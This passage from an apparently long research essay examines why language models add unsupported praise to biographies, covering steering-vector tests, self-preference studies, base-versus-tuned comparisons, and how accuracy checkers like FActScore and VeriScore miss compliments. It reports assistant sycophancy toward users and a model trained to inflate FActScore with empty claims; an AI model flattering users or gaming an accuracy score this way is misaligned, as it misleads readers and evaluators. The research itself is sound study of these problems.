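The cosine similarity of two such directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and for agreeing with a false one were almost identical (about 0.99). By layer 25 of the main model tested, their similarity was about 0.07. The direction for praising the user had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer.

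The researchers also added a multiple of one direction to the model's activity while it answered. Adding the praise direction produced many more compliments but hardly changed how often the model agreed with users, and adding the direction for false agreement hardly increased compliments. The same pattern appeared in models from other developers. A developer who stops a model from endorsing users' mistakes may therefore not reduce its compliments, and evidence that a model agrees too much is weak evidence that it praises too much.

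It is unclear whether calling Ilves a visionary uses the same direction as telling a user "You are fantastic". All the compliments in this experiment were addressed to the user, so the direction could represent praise in general or something narrower, such as gushing at the user. The researchers counted all exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic, whether or not the user was right, so the direction does not represent undeserved praise in particular.

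A researcher could add the user-praise direction while a model writes Ilves's biography and count the unsupported compliments. An increase would mean that praise of the user and praise of Ilves share some internal mechanism. It would not establish sycophancy by proxy, since both kinds of praise use many of the same words. A sharper test would subtract the direction, with and without "she was my mother" in the request. If this removed only the extra praise that appears when the user mentions the relationship, pleasing the user would explain that extra praise but not the rest. If it removed praise equally from both biographies, the direction would probably represent praise in general.

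### Changing one fact at a time

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one detail of a request and keeping the rest the same. The table shows how much unsupported praise to expect under each explanation.

| Change to the request | Unequal cost | Sycophancy by proxy | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilves is alive instead of dead | More | Little change | Less, because an obituary is less likely |
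| The user says "she was my mother" | Little change | More | More, if it suggests a tribute |
| The user denies any connection | Little change | Less | Little change |
| Ilves is a character in a novel | Less | Less, unless the user wrote the novel | Depends on the document |

Comparing praise of living and dead people is the most useful test of the view that praise is the safer answer, because the genre view predicts the opposite result. A model guided by legal risk should praise the living more than the dead, while one that imitates death notices should do the reverse. More praise of the dead would not entirely refute the safety view, since a strong effect of genre could hide a weak effect of caution. The researcher should also count adverse facts, because a cautious model may omit them.

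The daughter's request is harder to interpret because it changes both the user and the likely type of document. Asking for an encyclopedia entry every time would keep the document type roughly constant. If the entry written for the daughter were still warmer than one written for a stranger, sycophancy by proxy would be the better explanation. Preference training could explain either result, because raters could have taught the assistant both to be careful about real people and to please their relatives.

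### Praise for the developer's own people

Praise could also please the model's developer. In November 2025, users of X shared answers in which xAI's Grok rated Elon Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving. That may explain the worst answers, since leading questions can get a chatbot to give silly praise of almost anyone. But the episode is poor evidence for or against favouritism without a test of whether the same questions would have drawn equal praise of another executive.

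In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave a model two names and a list of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked it to put one of the names after each word. A score of 50% means no preference. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Claude" with a score of 90%. Through the developer API, the score was 51%.

The likely reason is that the website gives the model hidden instructions identifying it as ChatGPT, while the programming interface does not. When the researchers added that statement themselves, the preference returned. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. The same happened with companies. GPT-4o's score for favouring OpenAI over Google was 98% when it was told it was ChatGPT and 10% when it was told it was Gemini.

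The effect on the companies' chief executives was smaller. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Sundar Pichai runs Google and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic.

| Preference | Model told its true identity | Model told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80.2% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 97.3% | 95.9% |

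Even when GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it associated Google's chief executive with good words more than OpenAI's. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the executives' existing reputations limited the effect of the model's identity. For Gemini, the changes were tiny, and the change for Pichai over Amodei could be due to chance.

These results count against the idea that developers trained the models to admire their bosses. Trained favouritism should persist when a model is given a false name, but most of the preference for the company disappeared. The models seem instead to favour whatever they take to be theirs, including, in one variant, a fictional model called Kingo.

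Another of the experiments is closer to praise in prose than word association is. The researchers asked models to rate an applicant for a marketing job who had complimented one AI model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the applicant who praised GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, the averages were 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. The applicant is an absent third party, and the model's rating changed slightly with a compliment that had nothing to do with the job.

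A researcher could run the same kind of test on Grok by asking it identical leading questions about Musk, Altman and Pichai, first with its usual instructions and then with a statement that it was ChatGPT. If Grok then praised Altman extravagantly instead of Musk, it would be favouring its supposed maker. If it still praised only Musk that way, the cause would more likely be something particular to him, in Grok's training or in the posts about him that it reads on X.

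## What comparisons of models before and after training show

If models learn to flatter people from obituaries and press releases, a base model should already do it. If raters or developers teach the habit, it should appear or grow during later training. Some developers have released both versions of a model, so researchers can have each write about the same people. Researchers have made comparisons like this since 2022, but mostly to look for prejudice or political bias, and they have measured positive language rather than unsupported praise. On this evidence, base models already write about people in positive terms, and later training often makes them more positive, though not for every model or subject.

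### Early comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's early models complete sentences such as "The Atheist man was very" and used a program to rate the sentiment of the results. Preference training mainly made the text much more positive about every racial and religious group tested. It was harder to tell whether the differences between groups had changed.

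This comparison isolates the effect of preference training fairly well, because Anthropic skipped the usual earlier step of training the models on example answers. But the scores could have risen without any extra praise. Part of Anthropic's preference data came from workers who tried to provoke harmful or toxic answers and marked the worse of two. If a base model's completions were 20% insults, 50% neutral and 30% compliments, scored −1, 0 and 1, the average would be 0.1. Replacing every insult with something neutral would raise it to 0.3, with no new compliments. The sentiment program was also unreliable. For example, it gave a score near zero to a rather flattering description of an atheist who bases his ethics on reason and observation.

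Meta published more detailed results for Llama 2, a family of open models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave each model the first six to nine words of sentences from English Wikipedia and let it write the rest. They scored the opening and continuation together with VADER, the word-counting program that Quan and Shen later used on hotel summaries. The sentences about American actors and actresses are the closest to biography. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

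| Size | Actors: base | Actors: chat version | Actresses: base | Actresses: chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 13 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 34 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 70 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Every base model's text already scored as positive on a scale from −1 to 1. The base models also scored 0.12 to 0.20 higher for actresses than for actors, which is about as much as later training added for actors (0.14 to 0.19). Llama 2's pretraining text ends in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so the base models must have learned this tone almost entirely from human writing. That supports the genre view, at least for positive language in general.

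The results for occupations are less consistent. Across 18 categories, the average score of the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.36 to 0.43. The score for mental health jobs rose from 0.34 to 0.58, but the score for corporate titles, the base model's most positive category, fell from 0.66 to 0.58. Scores for theatre and industrial jobs also fell slightly. A general reward for praise should have raised every score. Later training seems to have made the tone more even, since the gap between the highest and lowest categories shrank from 0.48 to 0.29.

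The same tables include models from other developers, which did not all change in the same direction after training to follow instructions. The instruction-following version of MosaicML's MPT was less positive than its base version in 17 of the 18 occupational categories, while Falcon's was more positive than its base version in 17 of 18.

ChatGPT was more positive about every occupation than any other model tested, but more neutral about all four racial groups than any of the base models. Touvron and colleagues did not have ChatGPT's base model, so they could not measure what its training had changed. Still, ChatGPT's scores fit the idea that caution about a sensitive subject produces bland text rather than compliments.

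### What else Meta changed

The chat versions of Llama 2 differ from the base versions in more than preference training, as did the two versions of Llama 3.2 that Juzek and Ward compared. Meta first trained the Llama 2 chat models on example answers, and asked the people writing those answers to put harmlessness before helpfulness when the two conflicted. It also used context distillation, in which the model answers a prompt with an extra instruction added in front, and developers then train it to give the same answer without the instruction. In one of these instructions, Meta asked for responses that were "socially unbiased and positive in nature", and in another it asked for a reply that was "safe and positive". Some of the chat models' warmth may therefore come from Meta asking for it, even if raters did not prefer praise.

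Meta also trained versions of the model with different amounts of safety data and compared their answers to a request for comedy roast jokes. The version with no safety data supplied insults about stupidity and laziness. With a quarter of the data, the model first refused and then offered some milder jokes. With half or all of it, the model offered no jokes and recommended humour that would not hurt anyone. The answer from the version with all the data scored 0.93 on Meta's reward model for safety and 0.38 on its reward model for helpfulness, compared with 0.05 and 0.65 for the answer from the version with 1% of the data.

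This is only one prompt, but it is useful because Meta varied the safety data directly. As the model became more cautious, it replaced insults with refusals and advice, not compliments. This fits the earlier argument that caution mostly removes criticism.

### Public figures

The comparison is less complete for texts about individuals, such as biographies. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had 20 assistants and six base models write about 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators and journalists. Each model wrote 15 texts about each person in response to neutral requests, such as a request for the most important facts. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) towards the person. The assistants were more positive about figures on the left than about those on the right, and the base models showed a much smaller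 difference in the same direction.

The political gap can widen without models becoming kinder overall. Suppose a base model's average sentiment was 0.2 for the left and 0.1 for the right, and the assistant made from it averaged 0.4 and −0.1. The gap would have grown from 0.1 to 0.5, but the average over both sides would still be 0.15. Rozado left the base models out of his chart of average sentiment to avoid clutter, but he published all the texts and labels, so another researcher could calculate the averages without running any new models.

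Rozado points out that base models often ramble or ignore the request, and that researcher would have to deal with this problem. GPT-4o-mini would presumably label much of this text neutral. If 40% of a base model's texts rambled and scored 0, and the rest averaged 0.3, the overall average would be 0.18. Training that only stopped the rambling would raise the average to 0.3, and the model would appear to have become kinder.

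A larger study better shows how favourably finished assistants describe people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and judged what the writer probably thought of the person. Most answers were "positive" or "very positive", and relatively few were negative. The clearest exception was Teuken, a German model that tended to answer "very negative".

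This favourable average has several possible causes. The models graded their own work. Some of the people described deserve admiration, and the study had no grades for human-written articles about the same people for comparison. Buyl and colleagues discarded about 14% of the responses because the model had refused to answer or its description did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. Some of the missing descriptions would probably have been unfavourable. For example, Google's content filter blocked Gemini's answer about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The study included no base models, so it cannot show when in training the favourable tone appeared.

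On average, descriptions in Arabic and Chinese were the most favourable and those in Russian the least. This could mean that models copy the habits of their training text in each language, although different sets of models answered in different languages. Buyl and colleagues also mention that people in some cultures tend to give more socially desirable answers to surveys.

### The user and everyone else

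Later training might make models kinder to everyone, or only to the person they are talking to. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested something close to this with three small open models. Each model wrote messages as people with traits such as "friendly" or "lazy", then classified the writer of each message as warm or cold, or as competent or incompetent. In one condition, the writer was the user, who asked "What is your impression of me?" In the other, the user asked about the author of a text.

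The intended traits were warm in 48% of the messages and competent in 52%, so an accurate model would give positive answers about half the time. The table shows each model's rate of positive answers.

| Model and trait | Assistant, about user | Assistant, about author | Base, about user | Base, about author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, warm | 100.0% | 21.1% | 96.8% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, competent | 100.0% | 58.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
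| Llama 3.1 8B, warm | 95.9% | 52.5% | 48.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competent | 98.0% | 58.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, warm | 99.5% | 68.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, competent | 75.2% | 60.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The assistants called nearly every user warm and usually called them competent, but their answers about an unnamed author were positive much closer to half the time. This looks like ordinary sycophancy towards users rather than general kindness, and is some evidence against the idea that assistants overpraise absent people simply because they overpraise users.

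The assistants apparently had the information they needed to be more accurate. Deas and McKeown trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these distinguished warm messages from cold ones with 80% to 90% accuracy. An assistant that tells a rude user "you are warm" may therefore still have registered the rudeness internally. Similarly, a model could call Ilves a visionary even if its internal activity reflected how little evidence there was.

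Deas and McKeown suggest that later training may bring out the positive bias, because not all the base models shared it. But ten of the twelve figures for base models are above 90%, and both exceptions are from one model's judgements of warmth. For the unnamed author, the assistants gave fewer positive answers than the base models in five of the six comparisons. Taken at face value, this would mean that later training usually reduces praise of third parties.

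That reading is unreliable. The researchers had to reword the prompts for the base models, which are not built for conversation. A model that answers "competent" more than 99% of the time is hardly responding to the messages. The prompts also named the positive option first, and the base models may have tended to repeat it.

The most recent comparison also found less of a positive tilt when a model spoke about somebody else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions from surveys of people's values and compared their answers with those of real respondents. They gave each answer a weight, from 1/*N* for the least benevolent of *N* options to 1 for the most benevolent, and calculated:

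bias = average weight of the model's answers − average weight of people's answers

The average bias was 0.027, which on a question with four options is equivalent to moving about 11 answers in 100 up by one option. The bias was smallest when the model predicted which answer a described person would choose, larger when it played that person, and largest when it answered as itself. It was positive in all three cases.

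Li, Wang and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The tuned version was more benevolent at four of the five sizes tested, and the largest model showed the largest increase. This is better evidence than most that later training adds a positive tilt, because the study measured the tilt against human answers. But the study doesn't show that the tilt extends to praise. The bias was strongest for socially approved answers and for avoiding harm. The models' scores ranged only from −0.028 to 0.035 for "benevolent interpretation", the category that sounds closest to judging other people kindly.

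Some positive tilts appear before a model is trained as an assistant. In an experiment by Marks and Vollberg, a base model rated gains of money more strongly than equal losses, while people doing the same task rate the two about equally. Eight of the nine finished assistants in the experiment also rated gains more strongly overall, some by more than the base model and some by less. Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary, and how a model rates money may have little to do with how it describes a person.

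### Other reasons for a higher score

A tuned model can score higher than its base version without praising people more. Length is one reason. VADER adds up the values of the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total, *s*, into a score:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

A text with one positive word worth 2 points scores 0.46, while a text four times as long with four such words scores 0.90, even though positive words are equally frequent in both. If Llama 2's chat versions wrote longer continuations, the extra length alone would have raised their scores.

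The models in Meta's test also had no notes to work from, so a version that had become better at recalling an actor's real awards would look more flattering by this measure.

The same prompt can also lead the two versions to write different kinds of document. A base model given the start of a Wikipedia sentence will probably continue the article, while an assistant may treat the words as a message and reply to them. Anthropic's early test had the opposite problem because its prompts presented the sentence as part of a conversation in which an assistant cheerfully agrees to finish it. To continue the text, a base model had to imitate a helpful assistant. If the genre view is right about how much genre influences praise, these differences could matter a great deal.

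Reinforcement learning also makes a model's text less varied, which could exaggerate whatever tone was already most common. Bai and colleagues found that the gender biases of their large models after preference training were very similar to those of base models at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often. If mildly positive descriptions were already the most likely, training could increase positive language even if raters had no preference for it.

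Comparisons that use newer base models are also harder to interpret, because the web has contained a growing amount of chatbot writing since late 2022 and some of it ends up in pretraining data. A base model from 2026 that calls engineers visionaries may have learned the habit from earlier assistants. The habit would then appear to come from pretraining, although it could have begun in another model's preference training.

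### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would use a crossed design, giving every model the same facts about the same people and testing every combination of training stage, requested genre and the user's tie to the subject. Four training stages, three genres and three kinds of tie would make 36 combinations for each person. With notes on 50 invented people and ten drafts per combination, the experiment would produce 18,000 short biographies.

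OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, would suit this kind of comparison. Its developers have published versions from after four stages of training: pretraining, training on example answers, preference training and a final round of reinforcement learning. Comparing each version with the one before it would show what each step added, which comparing only the first and last cannot do.

The genres could be an encyclopedia entry, a staff profile and an obituary. The user would say "she was my mother", deny any connection to her or not mention one. Since base models do not reliably follow requests, every version of the model should receive the same document to continue, containing an email asking for the biography, the notes, a title and the opening words "Marta Ilves was". The researcher would repeat the test with the later versions in their usual chat format to see how much the format affects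 the results.

Counting unsupported compliments per sentence, after excluding rambling drafts, would remove much of the effect of length and incoherence. Researchers should also run the base model at a lower temperature. If it then praised people as much as the finished assistant does, later training might only have made the model more predictable.

The four explanations predict different results:

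| Explanation | Change with later training | Difference between genres | Effect of "she was my mother" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Little; the base model already praises | Large at every stage | Small once the genre is fixed |
| Preference training | A rise at the preference stage, in every genre | Remains | Little change |
| Praise as the safe answer | A rise when developers train for caution, with more adverse facts omitted | Remains | Little change |
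| Sycophancy by proxy | A rise when the user mentions no tie, but less when the user denies one | Remains | Grows with later training |

Researchers should compare odds as well as percentages. Suppose the base model had the rates of praise invented earlier for the genre view: 5% of sentences in encyclopedia entries, 40% in profiles and 60% in tributes. If preference training multiplied the odds of praise by 2.6 in every genre, the rates would rise to 12%, 63% and 80%. The rate would rise by 7 percentage points in encyclopedia entries and 23 in profiles, even though training had the same effect on the odds in both.

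Measuring how training affects sycophancy by proxy requires comparing the gap between users before and after training, because even a base model might write more warmly after an email from a grieving daughter. Suppose 24% of the base model's sentences about Ilves contain unsupported praise when the user is her daughter, and 20% when the user is a stranger. After preference training, the figures are 45% and 25%. The gap has grown from 4 percentage points to 20, so training would account for 16 points of it. The rise from 20% to 25% for the stranger would need another explanation.

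A rise in flattery during preference training could come from human preferences or from those of AI judges. If AI judges chose the better answers for the training data, the rise would not be evidence of human taste. To distinguish the two sources, a researcher would have to train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one on human choices and one on AI choices between the same pairs of answers.

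The experiment by Deas and McKeown already varies both the training stage and whether the model is judging the user or somebody else. It could be extended by replacing the one-word verdicts with biographies written from notes. But a result from OLMo 2 might not hold for the leading commercial assistants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the base versions of those models, so for now only the companies could run the full comparison on them.

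## Why factual-accuracy scores miss unsupported praise

Automatic tools for checking the accuracy of model-written biographies are bad at detecting unsupported praise. Some treat a compliment as a factual claim, so whether "visionary" counts as right or wrong depends on the judge. Others, including many of the newest, discard compliments before scoring, so a biography full of unsupported praise can score 100%.

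### Checking a biography claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced an influential version of the check and tested it on biographies. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia articles. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information. Other annotators compared these with Wikipedia and labelled each one "Supported", "Not-supported" or, if it had nothing to do with the request, "Irrelevant". The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

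score = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

A system's FActScore is its average over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71.5%. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to label each fact true or false.

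FActScore has no label for opinions. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they considered them "objective (not subjective or debatable)", and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats this premise. But when Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts, they classed five as subjective. One was a prediction that the achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman would prove "as heroic as those of the characters he portrayed". Wikipedia attributes that opinion to a writer for *The Guardian*, but Perplexity stated it without attribution. FActScore labeled this copied praise "unsupported", the same label it gives a wrong date.

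### What happens to "visionary"

The invented biography of Marta Ilves makes five checkable claims, of which only the number of bridges is wrong, and four evaluative ones, of which the notes justify only "award-winning". A real checker might split some of these claims further. With the notes as the source, the score depends on what the checker does with praise:

| Treatment of praise | Score as written | Score with the number corrected |
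|---|---|---|
| Counts the three unsupported compliments as unsupported | 5/9 = 56% | 6/9 = 67% |
| Accepts them as supported | 8/9 = 89% | 9/9 = 100% |
| Removes all four evaluative claims | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

In the first row, praise lowers the score, but a reader who saw only the 67% could not tell whether three compliments or three wrong dates had lowered it. In the other two rows, the corrected biography gets a perfect score even though it keeps all its unsupported praise. It would also get a perfect score if it left out the closure of Ilves's bridge, because the formula covers only what the text includes.

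FActScore could produce either of the first two rows. A strict judge would mark "visionary" as unsupported, while a lenient one might accept it because Ilves won a prize. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, used as the judge, mostly erred by accepting facts it should have rejected. Marking the compliments irrelevant would have the same effect on the score as marking them unsupported, because published scores count irrelevant facts in the total. For ChatGPT, 50.0 / (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) gives the reported 58.3%.

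According to *HalluLens* (2025), the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) also tries to check everything, splitting an answer into individual facts and looking them up with Google Search instead of in a fixed source. For a famous person, the search could return tributes and press releases, and a judge might accept an admirer's use of "visionary" as support for the same word in the answer.

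*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example in which SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a superlative about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first two are easy to confirm, so a single compliment can add both doubtful claims and ones that count as correct. SAFE has a step to remove irrelevant claims, but "Ilves was a visionary" is relevant to a request for her biography. The step was also unreliable when Song and colleagues tried it on five texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

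VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning single events or states that a reliable outside source could confirm. Its instructions exclude "subjective statements (e.g., opinions)", advice and personal stories. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's on several kinds of text and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements.

VeriScore also has a measure of recall, which penalises answers with too few facts:

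precision = supported claims / extracted claims

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the median number of claims extracted from all models' answers to the same kind of request. If K is 5, a biography of Ilves with four correct facts has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and a score of 0.89, no matter how many compliments it contains. Replacing facts with praise therefore lowers a model's VeriScore, but adding praise to the facts does not.

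Claimify, a Microsoft system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), removes praise from within sentences. A language model rewrites each sentence to keep only what a fact-checker could verify. In one example from its instructions, "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of effective leadership" becomes "John is the CEO of Company X". A sentence implying that someone is courageous is dropped entirely. Claimify would presumably reduce "A visionary in her field, she designed 40 small bridges" to the claim about the bridges.

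Metropolitansky and Larson ran several of these methods on 6,490 sentences written by Microsoft's Copilot. SAFE found at least one claim in 98.7% of the sentences, Claimify in 58.3% and VeriScore in 40.4%. The sentences that account for the difference may not be mostly praise, since Copilot's answers also contain advice, speculation and introductory remarks, but the difference shows how much text an accuracy score can leave out.

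### The rules in newer benchmarks

Most of the newer rules exclude opinions too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which checks the claims in Google's machine-written search summaries, is the clearest example. It excludes "opinions, praise, hype, or value judgments". Such a check could catch an invented lawsuit but would miss an invented compliment. *Nomad* (2026) excludes "opinions, general statements, or vague assertions". *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial assistants, does not count opinions and recommendations when calculating accuracy. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 doing the checking.

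*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) labels opinions instead of deleting them, but the label marks them as needing no supporting evidence. Greetings, disclaimers and the benchmark's own example, "Enjoy your fruit!", get the same label, so "Ilves was a visionary" could also be accepted without evidence.

The boundary between verifiable claims and subjective judgements is not always sharp. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) excludes subjective judgements from verifiable claims but allows subjective words that imply a measurable tendency, so "increasingly respected" might pass where "visionary" would not.

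*ClaimDB* (2026) is more useful for detecting praise. It tests whether models can judge claims against a database, including claims that the database can neither confirm nor refute, such as subjective and evaluative ones. The correct answer for these is that there is not enough information, so compliments stay in the test.

Excluding opinions also means that a model could improve its score by dropping the attribution from praise, even though a careful biographer should include it. Claimify's instructions require keeping the speaker when a sentence reports what someone said. If a model invents the sentence "Her colleagues called Ilves a visionary", a checker can look for those colleagues and find none, but it has nothing to check if the model simply calls her a visionary.

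### Raising the score with empty claims

A model can also raise its accuracy score by making claims that are true of almost anyone. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies made of such claims. Their examples include "has some achievements" and "has some impact". The model's FActScore rose from 54.0% for its normal biographies to 83.0% for the vague ones. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same kind of training.

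CORE is a filter that selects which claims to check. It starts from a list of statements that could apply to nearly any subject, such as "is a person" and "has some abilities". Another model estimates how probable each new claim is, given each statement on the list. The claim's weight is:

weight = the smallest value of −log(probability of the claim, given a listed statement)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Ilves had certain skills" has a probability of 0.98 given "Ilves has some abilities", while "Ilves designed 14 small bridges" never has a probability above 0.001. With natural logarithms, their weights are 0.02 and 6.9. CORE subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weights of the emptiest claims negative, and then chooses the set of claims with the highest total. No claim in the set may imply another, so repetition doesn't help either. With the filter, the empty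 Mistral biographies scored 36.2% instead of 83.0%, and the normal ones scored 49.6%. GPT-2's score fell to 0.68%.

Bland praise could raise a score in the same way, though Jiang and colleagues did not test compliments separately. The phrase "has some impact" is already close to "made an impact on her community". If a checker extracts the compliment and a lenient judge accepts it, the score goes up. A strict judge would lower the score, and a checker that removes all opinions would leave it unchanged.

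Rewriting claims can also let exaggerated praise raise a score. One of Claimify's examples changes "playing a pivotal role in Project Green" to "playing a role in Project Green". If Ilves's biography also said that she played a pivotal role in the county's road building, the rewritten claim would be that she played a role in it, which is true. That would raise the biography's score in the third row of the table from 4/5 to 5/6, or 83%, even though the biography had already given that fact.

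CORE would not reliably solve this problem. Its list of near-universal statements includes "is famous" and "is a star", so if a biography falsely called Ilves famous, CORE would discard the claim as uninformative before it reached the judge. "Visionary" would probably survive, because few people are visionaries, but the result would again depend on the judge.

### An autobiography checked against a life

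A study of an AI-written autobiography shows what a scorer can learn by separating unsupported claims from false ones. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, examined a book of 366 daily entries about her own life, which OpenAI's models had drafted in the first person. The models had a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her records. A language model then compared the main scene of each entry with her memoirs, talks and other documents, and gave it one of four verdicts:

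| Verdict | Meaning | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record corroborates the scene | 12 (3.3%) |
| Weak | Real people or places in an invented scene | 227 (62.0%) |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record to anchor the scene | 108 (29.5%) |
| Contradicted | The scene includes a false claim about her life | 19 (5.2%) |

A check for contradictions alone would have found a problem on about one day in twenty, but 354 of the 366 scenes lacked corroboration. Some of these may have happened without leaving a record, so Renze says they failed verification and uses "fabricated" only for the 19 contradicted days.

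The finding that few scenes could be verified is more reliable than the counts in the other categories. When two other AI raters each checked a sample of 60 days, they agreed with the original audit 95% and 98% of the time on whether a scene was verified. They agreed less on which of the four verdicts applied, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 for one rater and 0.57 for the other. In one disputed entry, Renze worked 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. Her job there is well documented but those hours are not, and the raters disagreed over whether the job alone was enough support for a verdict of "weak".

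Newer models did no better without her records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each rewrote the 60 sampled days, and none of their scenes could be verified. When GPT-5.4 was given relevant excerpts and told to use only corroborated material, still only 10 of its 60 scenes could be verified.

Renze measured invented events, not praise, and she was both user and subject, so any flattery would not be third-party flattery. The closest result to flattery is that up to five entries inflated her role at Evernote. The study covers only one life, and AI raters can share the same mistakes. Still, the "weak" category resembles a common form of unsupported praise, in which a model attaches an invented judgement to a real career, such as calling Ilves a visionary for her bridges.

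### The case for leaving opinions out

There are good reasons to keep opinions out of an accuracy score. On one view, "Ilves was a visionary" has no truth value, because it expresses admiration instead of describing the world. Even if it can be true, people may never agree on whether it is. FActScore assumes that people will not dispute whether a source supports a claim, and when two of its annotators labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them. They would probably agree less often about "lasting legacy". Song and colleagues also argue that scoring unverifiable content can penalise models unfairly, for example when a user has asked for a poem or advice rather than a list of facts.

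Including opinions would also make the score harder to interpret. If the score for Ilves's biography rose from 67% to 100%, an evaluator would not know whether the model had corrected three facts or deleted three compliments. A measure that excludes opinions is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a model gets dates wrong.

These arguments support scoring praise separately, but they don't justify leaving it unscored. An evaluator can check whether Ilves's notes support "visionary" without deciding whether she was one. Min and colleagues already define accuracy as support from a chosen source rather than truth in general. By that standard, the compliment is unsupported even if it has no truth value.

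Existing methods already do much of the necessary sorting. Claimify has to identify praise to remove it, and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model label each claim "objective" or "subjective". An evaluator could keep the subjective claims, set aside the criticism and advice, and check the remaining praise against the source. The accuracy score would stay the same, but a biography with five correct facts and three unsupported compliments would no longer appear flawless.

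## How to measure unsupported praise separately

An evaluator can check compliments against a source much as a fact-checker checks dates. The evaluator can also score unsupported blame, factual errors and missing adverse facts this way.

Tools such as FActScore and Claimify already split text into claims, and researchers have tested several ways of recognising promotional language. But nobody seems to have combined these methods to score biographies. The support labels, the set of four scores and the retention gap are proposals, and their reliability is unknown.

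### From notes to labels

The protocol has six steps:

1. Fix the source. Give the model a set of notes, and decide in advance whether anything else, such as a named encyclopedia article, may support its claims. Mark each fact in the source as favourable, adverse or neutral before reading any output.
2. Split the output into clauses, and separate the factual claims from the evaluative ones.
3. Mark each evaluative claim about the subject as positive or negative.
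4. Label each evaluative claim as attributed, justified or unsupported.
5. Check the factual claims against the source.
6. Record which favourable and adverse facts from the source appear in the output.

An attributed claim already appears in the source, either stated directly or reported as somebody's opinion. A justified claim does not appear in the source, but the facts there are enough to support it. Any other evaluative claim is unsupported.

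Splitting sentences into clauses prevents annotators from overlooking part of a sentence. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), student linguists labelled evaluative language in TED talks one sentence at a time. In one long sentence, a speaker said biologists get furious at a certain remark because there is "absolutely no evidence" yet for life beyond Earth. One student labelled only the fury, and the other labelled only the word "absolutely". Ilves's biography has similar sentences, such as the one that calls her a visionary and then gives the number of her bridges.

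### Four scores

The labels and checks give four numbers:

unsupported praise = unsupported positive claims / sentences

unsupported blame = unsupported negative claims / sentences

factual error rate = factual claims that the source contradicts / all factual claims

retention gap = share of favourable facts kept − share of adverse facts kept

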